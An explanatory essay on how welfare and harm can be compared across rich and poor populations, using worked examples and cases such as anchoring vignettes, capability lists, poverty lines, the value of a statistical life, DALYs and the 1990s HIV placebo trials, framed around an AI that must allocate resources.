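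An AI that found lower satisfaction after a transfer would need to know how officials had chosen the recipients before attributing the drop to the recipients' new wealth. Paying every eligible household in a village might avoid much of the harm.

### Why a 7 in one country may not be a 7 in another

Most of these studies compare people with their neighbours or their earlier selves, which protects the results from differences in how populations answer. If Mexicans call themselves "satisfied" more readily than Uruguayans do, this affects lottery winners and losers alike, so it largely cancels out when Galiani and colleagues compare the two groups within a settlement. Such differences can still distort the result when an AI compares the average scores of two countries.

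Scores can differ for reasons unrelated to how people feel. A translated word may be stronger or weaker than the original. People in some places avoid the ends of a scale more than people elsewhere. People can also differ in what they take the top of the scale to mean. Many surveys ask people to place themselves on a ladder whose highest rung is the best possible life for them. A villager who has never heard of anyone like her having running water may imagine a modest best life and put herself close to it. A city resident with more comforts but a more ambitious idea of what is possible may choose a lower rung.

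### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person or household that every respondent rates on the same scale they use for themselves. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004. Because everyone rates the same description, a researcher can treat differences in the ratings as differences in how people use the scale.

Suppose a survey asks two people how satisfied they are with their electricity supply. One lives in North and now gets 20 hours a day, while the other lives in South and gets 8. The survey then asks them both how satisfied two imaginary households would be with their supply.

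| Rating out of ten | North resident | South resident |
|---|---|---|
| Own supply | 6 | 7 |
| Imaginary household with 4 hours a day | 1 | 6 |
| Imaginary household with 12 hours a day | 4 | 9 |

South's resident scores their own supply higher than North's resident does. But North's resident rates their own supply above both imaginary households, while South's resident rates theirs between the two, so North's resident ranks higher after the adjustment. If the researcher also assumes that the steps on each person's scale are equal, they can set the 4-hour household to 0 and the 12-hour household to 1. North's resident then scores (6 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1.67 and South's scores (7 − 6)/(9 − 6) = 0.33.

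King and colleagues found such a reversal in surveys about how much say people had in their government's actions. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents rated theirs, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for decades. Respondents also rated characters in vignettes, one of whom lacked clean water, could not vote and suffered in silence. When the researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the characters, the Mexicans ranked higher.

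The method makes two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people judge the imaginary household by the standard they apply to themselves. It fails if South's residents are stoical about their own blackouts but sympathetic about other people's. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone pictures the same situation. It fails if a North resident reads "4 hours a day" and imagines a family that cannot cook, while a South resident imagines one with a gas stove. In 2011, Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both assumptions on older people in England who had rated their mobility and mental functioning. The main tests rejected both, even within a single country.

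The calculation above treats the whole difference in ratings as a difference in how people use the scale, which is a particular problem when people have adapted. South's resident may rate the 4-hour household at 6 because they use high numbers freely, but they may also know from experience that such a household would feel reasonably content, in which case the 6 is an accurate prediction. Anchoring everyone's answers to hours of electricity pushes the comparison towards an absolute standard, so an AI that used this calculation would be partly choosing a baseline while appearing only to clean the data. Vignettes about feelings ("she wakes up worried most mornings") would avoid this, though people would still have to understand "worried" in the same way.

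### Changed feelings or a changed scale

The same ambiguity affects the housing experiment. Galiani and colleagues point out that differences in how people use a scale don't bias a randomised trial, provided that the house doesn't change how they use it. But living in a dry house for a year could well change how people use the scale.

Suppose a woman's contentment with her home, on a scale nobody can observe, rises from 4 to 7 when she moves in, and she says she is satisfied whenever it is above 6. Eight months later, she says she isn't satisfied. Her contentment may have fallen to 5, or it may still be 7 and she now says "satisfied" only above 8, because she has started comparing her house with ones that have kitchens. Her survey answers would be the same in either case.

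The right baseline depends on which explanation is correct. If her feelings faded, her reference point has risen, so an AI that equates welfare with feelings should measure the benefit from that rising level and count less of it each month. If only her use of the scale changed, the AI should hold the scale fixed and keep counting the original gain.

One way to separate the explanations is to ask people to rate their past on today's scale. If the woman gave her old life 4 out of 10 at the time and gives her present life 6, she seems to have gained 2 points. If she now says her old life deserved only a 2, she has gained 4 on her current scale. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik used this idea in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), which combines Americans' ratings of their current lives with their ratings of the past. After correcting for changes in the scale, they found that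 Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, while average reported happiness hardly changed. The correction depends on memory, however, and people who want to believe their lives have improved may remember the past as worse than it was.

Which explanation is true could decide whether the housing programme gets funded. Suppose another programme costs the same and adds a steady 12 points to life satisfaction. If the families' feelings faded, the houses were adding only 8 points by the second year, and the other programme is better from then on. If the families felt just as satisfied but had started rating more strictly, the houses were still adding the equivalent of 20 points. An AI advising the charity should give it both figures and explain that the ranking depends on which explanation is true. It could also suggest asking the families to rate their old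 homes again.

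## What would an absolute welfare standard measure, and who would set it?

An AI that compares populations by satisfaction has to work out what each population's scores mean. It could avoid that problem by measuring something else on the same scale for everyone, such as nutrition. But then somebody has to decide what the scale includes, how much each item counts and where the minimum lies. The six-hour minimum in the electricity example was fairly easy to defend because vaccines spoil if they get too warm, but most of what makes a life go well has no such physical cut-off.

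### What people can do and be

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) used the example of a disabled man to argue for measuring capabilities. The man gets less enjoyment than other people from each extra bit of income, so a utilitarian would give him less money. Rawls would give him nothing extra, because Rawls judged advantage by goods such as income and liberties, and the man has as much of these as anyone. Someone who wanted to equalise happiness would help him only if he were miserable, and he isn't, because he has a sunny temperament (or, as in the cases of adaptation, has learned to expect little). Yet he can't get around, and most people think this gives him a claim to help. Sen concluded that all three approaches leave out what a person is able to do, such as move about, eat adequately, find shelter and take part in the life of the community.

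In a later lecture, *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) used a bicycle to distinguish capabilities from goods and from pleasure. Sen would measure whether people can get about. An AI that counted bicycles instead would overlook that some owners cannot ride, and one that measured pleasure would overrate the mobility of a cheerful person who never leaves the house.

Opportunities are hard to observe, so analysts usually record what people achieve. This works well enough for nourishment, since few people who could eat properly choose not to. What people consume is a less reliable measure. Sen notes that the Indian state of Kerala had the country's lowest average calorie intake and its highest longevity, partly because of better medical services and partly, he thought, because people there needed fewer calories. An AI that allocated food by average calorie intake would have given Kerala priority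 over states that needed it more.

Nussbaum went further than Sen and listed ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a government owes every person a minimum level of each, and cannot make up for a shortfall in one with more of another. An AI applying the list would therefore judge each population on each capability separately and produce no overall score. If South's residents ate well but could not go out safely on unlit streets, extra food would not compensate them. When a government cannot bring everyone up to every minimum, Nussbaum calls the choice tragic, because someone will be wronged whatever it does. It is useful for a government to admit this, but the admission doesn't help an AI decide which district's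 power to cut tonight.

### Equivalent income

The economist Marc Fleurbaey has developed a measure, equivalent income, that takes the weights from people's own priorities. The analyst sets a reference level for each thing that matters besides income, such as full health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, at those reference levels, they would consider exactly as good as their present situation.

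Leila earns €2,000 a month and has chronic back pain. She would regard €1,200 with a healthy back as equally good, so her equivalent income is €1,200. Karl earns €1,500 and is healthy, so his equivalent income is €1,500. Karl is better off on this measure, although he earns less. The measure depends only on how each of them ranks combinations of income and health, not on how cheerful they are.

The analyst could also have used back pain as the reference. Leila already has it, so her equivalent income would be her actual €2,000. Karl minds the idea of back pain less than she does, and would consider living on €1,800 with back pain as good as his present life.

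| | Income | Health | Equivalent income (reference: full health) | Equivalent income (reference: back pain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | €2,000 | Back pain | €1,200 | €2,000 |
| Karl | €1,500 | Full health | €1,500 | €1,800 |

Changing the reference reverses the ranking only because Leila and Karl disagree about how bad the pain is. If they had the same priorities, the same person would come out ahead at any reference level. Fleurbaey favours good health as the reference because he thinks that when two people are both healthy, income alone should determine who is better off, whatever either of them thinks about being ill. That is a sensible reason, but it is an ethical judgment that cannot be derived from people's preferences.

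For electricity, the reference could be 24 hours a day. In the earlier example, the household in North has €400 a month and the one in South has €100, and for both, halving the hours of power is as bad as halving the money. North's equivalent income is €400. South's household has a third of the reference hours, so its equivalent income is €33. A cut would lower North's figure to €333 or South's to €17. An AI that added up equivalent incomes would cut South, because that lowers the total by €17 instead of €67. Fleurbaey would give priority to whoever has the lowest equivalent income, so an AI following that rule would cut North.

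Equivalent income is also more vulnerable to adaptation than capabilities are. A woman who has come to think of untreated pain as normal might give up very little income to be rid of it, and would then look almost as well off as a healthy woman with the same income.

### Leather shoes and linen shirts

Sen argues that poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities but often relative in terms of goods, so an absolute standard can still allow for people needing different things in different places. His main example comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. Smith also wrote that a day-labourer in the Europe of his time needed a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. The goods differ, but the capability is the same: being able to appear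 in public without shame. It is absolute because the labourer wants to avoid shame, not just to be less ashamed than his neighbours.

Sen also gives more practical examples. A child may need a television to follow lessons at a school that assumes every home has one. Where most families own cars, public transport may be so poor that a family without a car is stuck. Once most homes have freezers, food shops may change in ways that make it hard to manage without one.

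North's residents can use this argument. If North's shops sell food by the week because everyone has a freezer, a family there may need more electricity to eat properly than a South family that buys fresh food each morning. An AI should count that extra need, since it would be holding both families to the same standard of nourishment.

It is harder to limit what a person needs to avoid shame. Peacock (2017), in *An Embarrassment of Riches and a Surplus of Shame*, argues that Sen's account allows for an "affluent poor", depending on which community is the reference group. On a street of millionaires, a person might need a very expensive car to avoid embarrassment. The more narrowly an AI defined the community, the closer its absolute standard would come to local expectations.

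### Townsend's objection

The British sociologist Peter Townsend thought that needs themselves, and not just the goods that meet them, depend on society. He was reacting to a long tradition of measuring British poverty by a fixed list of necessities. Surveys of York that used the same standard for both years had found 31 percent of the working class in poverty in 1936 and less than 3 percent in 1951, and politicians concluded that poverty was nearly over. Townsend set a poverty line at 140 percent of the basic state benefit, plus rent, and found that one in seven Britons was poor in 1960.

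Dunn (2021), in *Necessities Laid Bare*, quotes Townsend's definition of poverty as lacking the diets, amenities and activities that are "common or customary in society". According to Boltvinik, in *Peter Townsend y el rumbo de la investigación sobre pobreza*, Townsend surveyed about 2,000 British households to find where poverty began and scored them on 12 signs of deprivation. These included having no refrigerator, no holiday away from home in the past year and no cooked breakfast on most days. Deprivation rose slowly as income fell, then much faster below about 150 percent of the basic benefit, so Townsend set the poverty line there. He also proposed a cruder line, a fixed percentage of average income, and the European Union and the OECD now use such lines.

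Sen objected that a purely relative poverty line misses losses and gains that everyone shares. During the Dutch famine in the winter of 1944–45, people were starving, but their incomes relative to one another need not have changed much. Dunn gives a modern example in which Bulgaria had a lower poverty rate than Britain on the usual relative measure, although poorer Britons had noticeably higher living standards. Sen offered Townsend a compromise, saying they did not disagree if "relative" described the goods people need and "absolute" described the capabilities those goods support.

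Townsend rejected an absolute standard in 1985. He argued that society, and especially the state, creates needs and also decides who gets the resources to meet them. By Boltvinik's account, he thought even hunger was a social and relative idea, and he feared that talk of absolute needs would make the meagre benefits paid in rich countries seem more than enough. He saw Sen's theory as a sophisticated version of the individualism of neoclassical economics.

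The political worry was reasonable, given what politicians had made of the York figures. It applies less well to Sen, who counted taking part in the life of the community as a basic capability and had said that an absolute need can change over time. Boltvinik also points out that Townsend never addressed the distinction between capabilities and goods, on which the compromise depended. Townsend's strongest point is that someone has to find out what taking part requires in each society. His survey tried to do that, but using a percentage of average income does not. Boltvinik, who greatly admired Townsend, also criticizes the use of a percentage, because a rise in average income doesn't show that customs have changed.

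Dunn's review of surveys from several parts of the world supports a position between the two. People think that what counts as a necessity depends on the society, but not that needs grow in proportion to average income.

### Two World Bank poverty lines

The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) raised the international poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 per person per day. The new line is in 2021 international dollars, which are adjusted so that a dollar buys about the same everywhere. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, the number of people in extreme poverty fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. The United Nations' *No poverty* page gives a slightly higher estimate for 2026, about 826 million.

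The Bank also reports a societal poverty line, which rises with a country's income. In the version for 2017 prices, the line was $1.15 plus half the country's median daily income or consumption, with a minimum of $2.15, which matched the international line at the time. The table follows a worker on $5.80 a day in a country where every income doubles.

| | Before | After every income doubles |
|---|---|---|
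| Median income | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| Worker's income | $5.80 | $11.60 |
| Fixed line | $2.15 (not poor) | $2.15 (not poor) |
| Societal line | $6.15 (poor) | $11.15 (not poor) |
| 60 percent of the median | $6.00 (poor) | $12.00 (poor) |

The societal line rises by less than the worker's income, so the worker escapes poverty. Under the purely relative line, doubling everyone's income doesn't change who counts as poor. The societal line fits Dunn's evidence better than the other two lines do, but someone still has to choose the exact formula.

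The fixed line is absolute in that it is the same for everyone, but its level also comes from local standards, in this case what governments in some of the world's poorest countries regard as a minimum. To set it, the Bank converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries to international dollars and took the median. This was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, rounded to $3.00. Governments in these countries typically work out the cost of a food basket that reflects what people there eat, then add an allowance for other needs.

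The line can also move for reasons unrelated to how people live. Better surveys in low-income countries recorded more consumption, which led governments to raise their national lines. Together with new prices and new survey data, this increased the Bank's estimate of extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million people to 838 million. The estimate rose by 111 million in Sub-Saharan Africa and fell by 45 million in South Asia, so an AI dividing aid between the two regions by these figures would have shifted money to Africa. The Bank says it applied the same method to better data. The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) notes that the Bank's commission on global poverty, chaired by the economist Tony Atkinson, had advised it to leave the line unchanged until 2030. An AI could use the new line for current decisions and keep the old one to judge progress.

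The Bank uses the $3.00 international poverty line to compare countries, but considers a country's own poverty line far more appropriate for deciding whom to help within that country.

### Just above and just below the line

A threshold can make a tiny difference in income look like a large difference in welfare. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of 10,000 live on $1.00 a day, another 1,000 live on $2.80, and everyone else lives above the $3.00 poverty line. An AI can give away $200 a day, which is 20 cents for each person in one of the two poor groups. Which group it chooses depends on how it measures poverty.

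The simplest measure is *H*, the share of people below the line. Another multiplies *H* by *I*, the poor's average shortfall as a fraction of the line. Sen proposed a measure that also takes account of inequality among the poor:

*P* = *H* × [*I* + (1 − *I*) × *G*]

Here *G* is the Gini coefficient of incomes among the poor, which is 0 if they all have the same income and close to 1 if a few of them have nearly all the income. The economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed squaring each person's shortfall before averaging, so that large shortfalls count much more than small ones.

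| Measure of poverty | Now | If the $2.80 group gets the money | If the $1.00 group gets the money | The AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share below the line | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 | The $2.80 group |
| Average shortfall | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.067 | Either |
| Sen's measure | 0.103 | 0.067 | 0.093 | The $2.80 group |
| Average squared shortfall | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.036 | The $1.00 group |

Sen designed his measure to be sensitive to the poorest, but it favours people who are nearly at the line. He knew that crossing the line could have a large effect on the measure, and defended this. If the line marks the point at which people can take part in their community or appear in public without shame, crossing it is an important change in their lives. The defence works for a line like that, but the $3.00 line is a rounded median. If the Bank had not rounded off four cents, someone on $3.02 would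 be below the line.

Squaring the shortfall removes the reward for pushing people just over the line. The measure still gives no weight to anyone living on $3.01 a day, so an AI using it should also look at higher lines, such as the World Bank's $4.20 and $8.30 lines for middle-income countries.

### Weights, and how far an AI can go without them

Sen concedes in his 1979 lecture that combining several capabilities into one index is a serious problem, and that the weights will depend on the culture. (Health agencies have assigned similar numerical weights to illnesses, in the disability-adjusted life years described in the next section.) But an AI can often rank some options without exact weights. The figures below are the percentages of people in three imaginary regions who reach a minimum level of nourishment and of schooling.

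| Region | Well nourished | Adequately schooled |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | 50 | 60 |
| Coast | 70 | 80 |
| Plain | 80 | 45 |

Hill is worse off than Coast on both measures, so it ranks below Coast whatever the weights. It is worse off than Plain if nourishment gets more than a third of the total weight. If everyone consulted thinks nourishment should get between 50 and 90 percent, they all agree that Hill is the worst off, and an AI can send help there first without settling their dispute over the exact weight. They may still disagree about which of the other two regions is worse off, because Plain ranks above Coast once nourishment gets more than about 78 percent.

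A partial ranking of this kind shows which conclusions depend on the disputed weights, but it doesn't remove the dispute. Sen says that partial rankings need supplementing with established conventions about what matters most. If the AI had to choose between Coast and Plain, somebody would have to supply such a convention.

### Whose list is it?

The philosophers and officials who write these lists may mistake their own culture's priorities for everyone's. Terlazzo and Barnes criticized Nussbaum partly on these grounds. Nussbaum replies that nobody has to use the opportunities on her list, and that she words its items generally so that each country can work out the details. This answers the charge that the list forces people to live in a certain way, but not the objection that some items, such as play or relations with other species, should not be on it at all.

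Another approach is to ask the public. In *Poor Britain* (1985), Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley asked people in Britain which items they regarded as necessities, and counted people as deprived only if they lacked those items because they couldn't afford them. The affordability condition also addressed the criticism of Townsend's index that some people skip cooked breakfasts because they don't like them. In *Adapting the consensual definition of poverty* (1997), Halleröd, Bradshaw and Holmes regard the method as one of the most important contributions to modern poverty research, and think it has an advantage over expert definitions because it relies on the population's own value judgements.

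Townsend trusted public opinion less, because he thought the public had a "severely limited conception of need". People may also leave out things they have never had. And if each country writes its own list, an AI again has no common scale.

Sen has declined to fix one list for all purposes because he thinks each society should debate publicly what belongs on its own. Public debate has an advantage over a survey because people can hear about possibilities they hadn't considered, as the women in Andhra Pradesh did. It is weaker in places where those women would not have been allowed to speak.

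A thin list, limited to things like nourishment, shelter and freedom from preventable disease, leaves much less to argue about. Sen observes that the goods these require also vary less between societies than the goods needed for self-respect. However, a thin list leaves out much of what Townsend cared about, and it cannot rank two populations that both have everything on it. It would be enough for the dispute over the poisoned river, since any plausible list includes safe drinking water. But if North and South both had enough power for their clinics, kitchens and water pumps, an AI with only a thin list would have no basis for deciding which should lose power for four hours.

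## How have health, climate and aid institutions weighed harms in rich and poor countries?

Public institutions compared harms across populations long before anyone considered using an AI to do it, and every rule they adopted contains a baseline. Economists valued lives by what people would pay out of their own incomes. Epidemiologists measured every death against one ideal lifespan. Medical researchers argued over whether patients in a trial should get the best care available in their own country or the best care available anywhere. A charity evaluator asked poor people how they would trade off lives against income.

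### The value of a statistical life

A government that tightens an air pollution rule doesn't know whose life it will save, so economists ask what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. That $10 million is called the value of a statistical life. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, stress that this value describes how people trade money against small risks, not the price anyone puts on preventing a certain death.

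Few researchers have asked these questions in poor countries. Robinson and colleagues looked for studies from 172 low- and middle-income countries and found 26 that met their criteria, from 15 countries, none of which is still classed as low-income. Analysts therefore usually take a rich country's value and scale it down:

*V*(poor) = *V*(rich) × (income in poor country ÷ income in rich country)^ε

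Here ε is the income elasticity, which sets how fast the value falls as income falls. If the rich country's value is $10 million and the poor country's income is one-twentieth of the rich country's, the poor country's value is $500,000 with an elasticity of 1 and about $112,000 with an elasticity of 1.5. An elasticity above 1 is plausible for very poor people, who have to spend most of their money on food and other urgent needs, but the evidence for any particular number is weak. Robinson and colleagues excluded 12 of the 27 estimates they found as implausibly high or low, and the other 15 implied elasticities from 1.1 to 2.6.

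This method's baseline is each person's current income and level of risk. That is reasonable when the same people pay for a policy and benefit from it. A ministry in a poor country that spent $10 million per life saved on safer roads would be taking money that its citizens would rather spend on food or clinics. The low value the method assigns to reducing their risk reflects how little money they have, and doesn't imply that their lives matter less. The baseline is much harder to defend when people in rich countries cause the risk and people in poor countries bear it.

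### The 1995 climate report

In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, was preparing a chapter on the economic costs of warming. The economist David Pearce and his colleagues had valued a life at $1.5 million in the richest countries and $100,000 in poorer ones, according to New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995).

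India's delegation called the analysis "absurd and discriminatory" and urged other countries to reject it, as Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?* recounts. At a meeting in Geneva that July, the governments of India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors, according to Down To Earth's *Choppy weather at climate meet*. Some criticism came from rich countries. The Independent reported that Sir Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to the British prime minister, thought the calculations "ludicrous". Pearce told Times Higher Education that the critics did not understand the method.

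The critics' practical worry was that low values for poor people's lives would make the damage from warming look small. Suppose a cut in emissions costs rich countries $30 million and prevents 10 deaths there and 100 deaths in poor countries. At the chapter's values, the lives saved are worth 10 × $1.5 million + 100 × $100,000 = $25 million, so the policy fails a cost-benefit test. If every life counted at $500,000, they would be worth $55 million and it would pass. Times Higher Education reported that the chapter's revised summary acknowledged that giving every life the same value would have reversed its conclusion.

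Pearce was right that the figures described what people could afford to pay, but this doesn't settle whether ability to pay is the right measure. Robinson and colleagues prefer to ask what people would pay, partly because most policies spend money on improvements rather than compensate people for damage. Emissions from abroad look more like damage. The relevant sum may therefore be how much money people would accept in return for bearing the risk, as with the poisoned river, and their income doesn't limit that amount.

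According to Global Dashboard, developing countries blocked the report, its authors had to redo the analysis, and publication was delayed by six months. IPCC (2007) records that the panel's 2001 assessment recommended basing the value of every life on average world income, to treat all human beings as equal. Global Dashboard therefore exaggerates when it adds that nobody has dared to touch the value of life in an IPCC assessment since the dispute.

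### Equity weights

Another way to correct for unequal incomes is to keep the money values and apply equity weights. An equity weight multiplies a person's gains and losses by the welfare an extra dollar brings them, relative to the welfare it brings someone at a chosen reference income. If utility is the logarithm of income, the welfare from an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so a person with a twentieth of the reference income gets a weight of 20.

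Let *r* be the poor country's income divided by the rich country's, and take the rich country's income as the reference. The poor country's statistical life is then worth

*V*(rich) × *r*^ε × (1 ÷ *r*) = *V*(rich) × *r*^(ε − 1)

With an elasticity of 1, the exponent is zero and the two lives have the same value. Other elasticities give a different result.

| Income elasticity | Poor country's value, unweighted | Poor country's value × 20 | Rich country's value |
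|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $910,000 | $18.2 million | $10 million |
| 1 | $500,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1.5 | $112,000 | $2.2 million | $10 million |

What people will pay for safety depends on how much welfare they would lose by dying, divided by how much welfare a dollar brings them. The equity weight multiplies this amount by the welfare a dollar brings, which leaves only the welfare lost by dying. If the elasticity is 1.5 and utility is logarithmic, the poor person loses less than a quarter as much welfare by dying as the rich person does. An analyst might accept this, because the poor person has fewer comforts to lose, or might conclude that the assumed utility curve is wrong. A purely welfarist AI that trusted both assumptions would have to treat the poor person's death as the smaller loss. The IPCC rules this out by using the same value for every life, on the ground that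 people are equal.

Equity weights also apply to costs. If a poor country pays for its own cleaner air, a weight of 20 multiplies both what its people spend and what they gain, so the decision stays the same. The weights change a decision only when costs and benefits are split differently between richer and poorer people, as they are in climate policy.

Official guidance still starts from values that differ by country. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* puts the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union and $2.7 million for the world as a whole. For a single country, it recommends scaling the relevant group's value by income with an elasticity of 1 and, if the country is poor, checking whether the result holds with an elasticity of 1.5. It accepts that a common value may suit a policy shared across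 the European Union, or an air pollution or climate policy that affects several countries, but notes that most studies of deaths from climate change still use a different value for each country.

The World Health Organization's interim values for reducing the risk of death are also based on income. Pega, Momen and colleagues calculated them for 182 member states in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*. They say analysts must therefore also show how a policy's benefits and costs fall on different populations. An AI that considered only the total would not follow that part of the guidance.

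### One ideal lifespan for everyone

Health agencies avoid the problem of unequal incomes by measuring harm in years. A disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, is one lost year of healthy life. A population's total is the years people lose by dying early plus a fraction of each year they live with illness or disability. That fraction, called the disability weight, runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death.

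The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of these figures, applies an absolute standard by measuring early deaths everywhere against the same reference life expectancy. Suppose the reference gives a five-year-old 80 more years, while five-year-olds in one poor country can expect 60. The study treats a five-year-old's death there as equally bad as one in the richest country, counting 80 lost years for each. If it used local life expectancy, it would count the poor child's death as a quarter less bad because other dangers in that country shorten lives.

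The reference lifespan is a good baseline for describing how much a population is losing to early death, but using it to estimate what a programme will achieve overstates the gain in poor countries. A vaccine that saves a child in a poor country adds about 60 years of life, not 80, unless living conditions also improve. An AI that ranked vaccine programmes by the years they would add would therefore favour the richer country, all else being equal. An agency might still use the reference lifespan to decide where to spend money because it thinks children's lives should count equally.

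### Do people agree about which conditions are worse?

One set of disability weights for the world would be hard to justify if people in different countries ranked illnesses differently. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) tested whether they do in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, for the Global Burden of Disease study. As Burstein (2015) describes the method, they surveyed the public in the United States, Peru, Bangladesh, Indonesia and Tanzania, and ran an open internet survey that drew people from 167 countries. The main question described two people's conditions in everyday language and asked which person was healthier. The more people agreed on who was healthier, the further apart the researchers placed the two conditions on the scale.

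The answers were similar across countries. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues concluded that worries about variation between settings may be overstated. But Bangladesh was one of the poorest places surveyed, so agreement was weakest in one of the populations where the weights matter most.

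The health economist Erik Nord argued in 2013 that the meaning of the weights was unclear and that the study overstated how far countries agreed. The wording of the question supports the first criticism. People in Tanzania and the United States can agree that someone who cannot walk is less healthy than someone with mild asthma, yet disagree about whose life is going worse, because that depends on wheelchairs, paved roads and available work. Burstein says the weights are meant to capture how severely a condition limits someone's functioning, not how much welfare they lose. A welfarist AI that simply minimised DALYs would ignore that distinction.

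The choice of question can also change the weights greatly. GiveWell (2020) notes that blindness had a weight of 0.6 in 2008, so ten years of blindness counted as six lost years. The 2012 study gave it a weight of about 0.2. Blindness had not become less of a burden, but a charity that relied on the new weight would have valued sight-restoring surgery a third as much. The same study gave secondary infertility, the inability to have another child, a weight below 0.01. That may be a fair judgment about health, but it is a poor measure of the welfare of a woman in a place where husbands abandon wives who have too few children.

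A common weight can therefore miss a harm that is large only because of where someone lives. But unlike a baseline set by local expectations, it doesn't ignore a harm because people are used to it.

### Placebos in trials of HIV drugs

In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug zidovudine could prevent many mothers from passing HIV to their babies. About 25 percent of babies in the placebo group caught the virus, compared with 8 percent in the treated group. Mothers took the drug during pregnancy and received it intravenously during labour, and their babies then took it for six weeks. The treatment cost about $800, far more than health systems in most poor countries could pay.

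Researchers then began testing shorter and cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, and in most of these trials some of the women received a placebo. In 1997, Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the American advocacy group Public Citizen called the trials unethical in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers knew of a treatment that worked and were withholding it from women, some of whose babies would catch HIV as a result. Nobody could have run such a trial in the United States, where doctors would have had to offer the women zidovudine.

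Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the two American health agencies behind much of the research, defended it in the same journal. They argued that the usual care in these countries was no drug at all, so the women who got a placebo were no worse off than if the trial had never taken place. They added that health ministries that could never afford the long course needed to know how much good the short one did compared with no treatment, and a trial showing only that it was somewhat less effective than the long course would not tell them. Lurie and Wolfe replied that researchers already knew enough about transmission without treatment to compare the two courses directly.

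The two sides largely agreed about the facts but used different baselines. The defenders used a counterfactual baseline, comparing each woman's outcome with what she would have had under local care without the trial. The critics used an absolute standard, the best proven care anywhere. The defenders' comparison is correct but leaves out what researchers owe the patients they enrol. Researchers who could supply the drug are more like a doctor who owes treatment than a passing stranger. The defenders' baseline also requires the least of researchers where local care is worst. If there is no local care, a trial can give its control group nothing and, by this measure, harm no one.

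The defenders' strongest argument was that the trials would help future patients. In one of the trials, in Thailand, a short course of zidovudine cut transmission from about 19 percent to 9 percent. For every 200 women given the placebo, about 19 more babies caught HIV than if the women had been given the short course. The result gave governments good reason to pay for a treatment that could protect many thousands of babies, and researchers then stopped giving placebos in similar trials. An AI that simply maximised welfare would have approved the placebo trial if it expected the placebo to make the result come sooner or be more persuasive. The critics thought the researchers had a duty to the women in the trial that such a calculation could not override.

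The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), the main international statement of ethics for medical research, now mostly supports the critics' position. It requires researchers to test a new treatment against the best proven one, with two exceptions. They may use a placebo if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling scientific reasons and going without the best proven treatment does not expose participants to additional risk of serious or irreversible harm. HIV infection is both serious and irreversible, so it is hard to see how the 1990s trials could meet this condition. The declaration does not specify whether "best proven" means best in the world or best available locally, so defenders of local care can still argue for the second reading.

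RedBioética UNESCO (2024), a Latin American and Caribbean bioethics network, argues that the declaration still permits too much because the 2008 and 2013 versions loosened the protections on placebo use and on participants' access to treatment after a trial. But it says other international standards protect participants even less.

### Asking people in Kenya and Ghana

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, must decide how many people's incomes a charity would have to raise to do as much good as saving one life. Until 2019 it used the median of its own employees' answers. The people its grants were meant to help had no direct say, and GiveWell found almost no research on what they would choose. It therefore paid the research firm IDinsight to ask people in similar circumstances.

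*Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,820 people in Kenya and Ghana whose households consumed an average of $329 per person a year. The surveyors described an imaginary disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and asked how much people would pay, in instalments, for a medicine that would reduce this to 15. Among those who understood the risks well enough, the average was $393 after adjusting for local prices, which implies a statistical life worth about $79,000. This is more than double what the transfer formula predicts with an elasticity of 1.5, so analysts who use that elasticity may be undervaluing very poor people's lives.

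The surveyors also asked people to choose between programmes for their community. One might save six children and give cash to a few families, while the other saved five children and gave cash to many more. Thirty-eight percent of people always chose to save the extra child, even when the offer reached 10,000 payments of $1,000, or $10 million. The share was 52 percent in Ghana and 24 percent in Kenya. Some of these people said that life was sacred and could not be compared with money.

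These refusals make an average almost meaningless. In the central estimate, saving a child was worth 91 payments of $1,000. The separate estimates were 15 payments for Kenya and 201 for Ghana, and the Ghanaian estimate had a standard error of more than 1,300. An AI that used each country's own answers would value a child's life about thirteen times as highly in Ghana as in Kenya, even though the data are too imprecise to tell whether the two countries differ.

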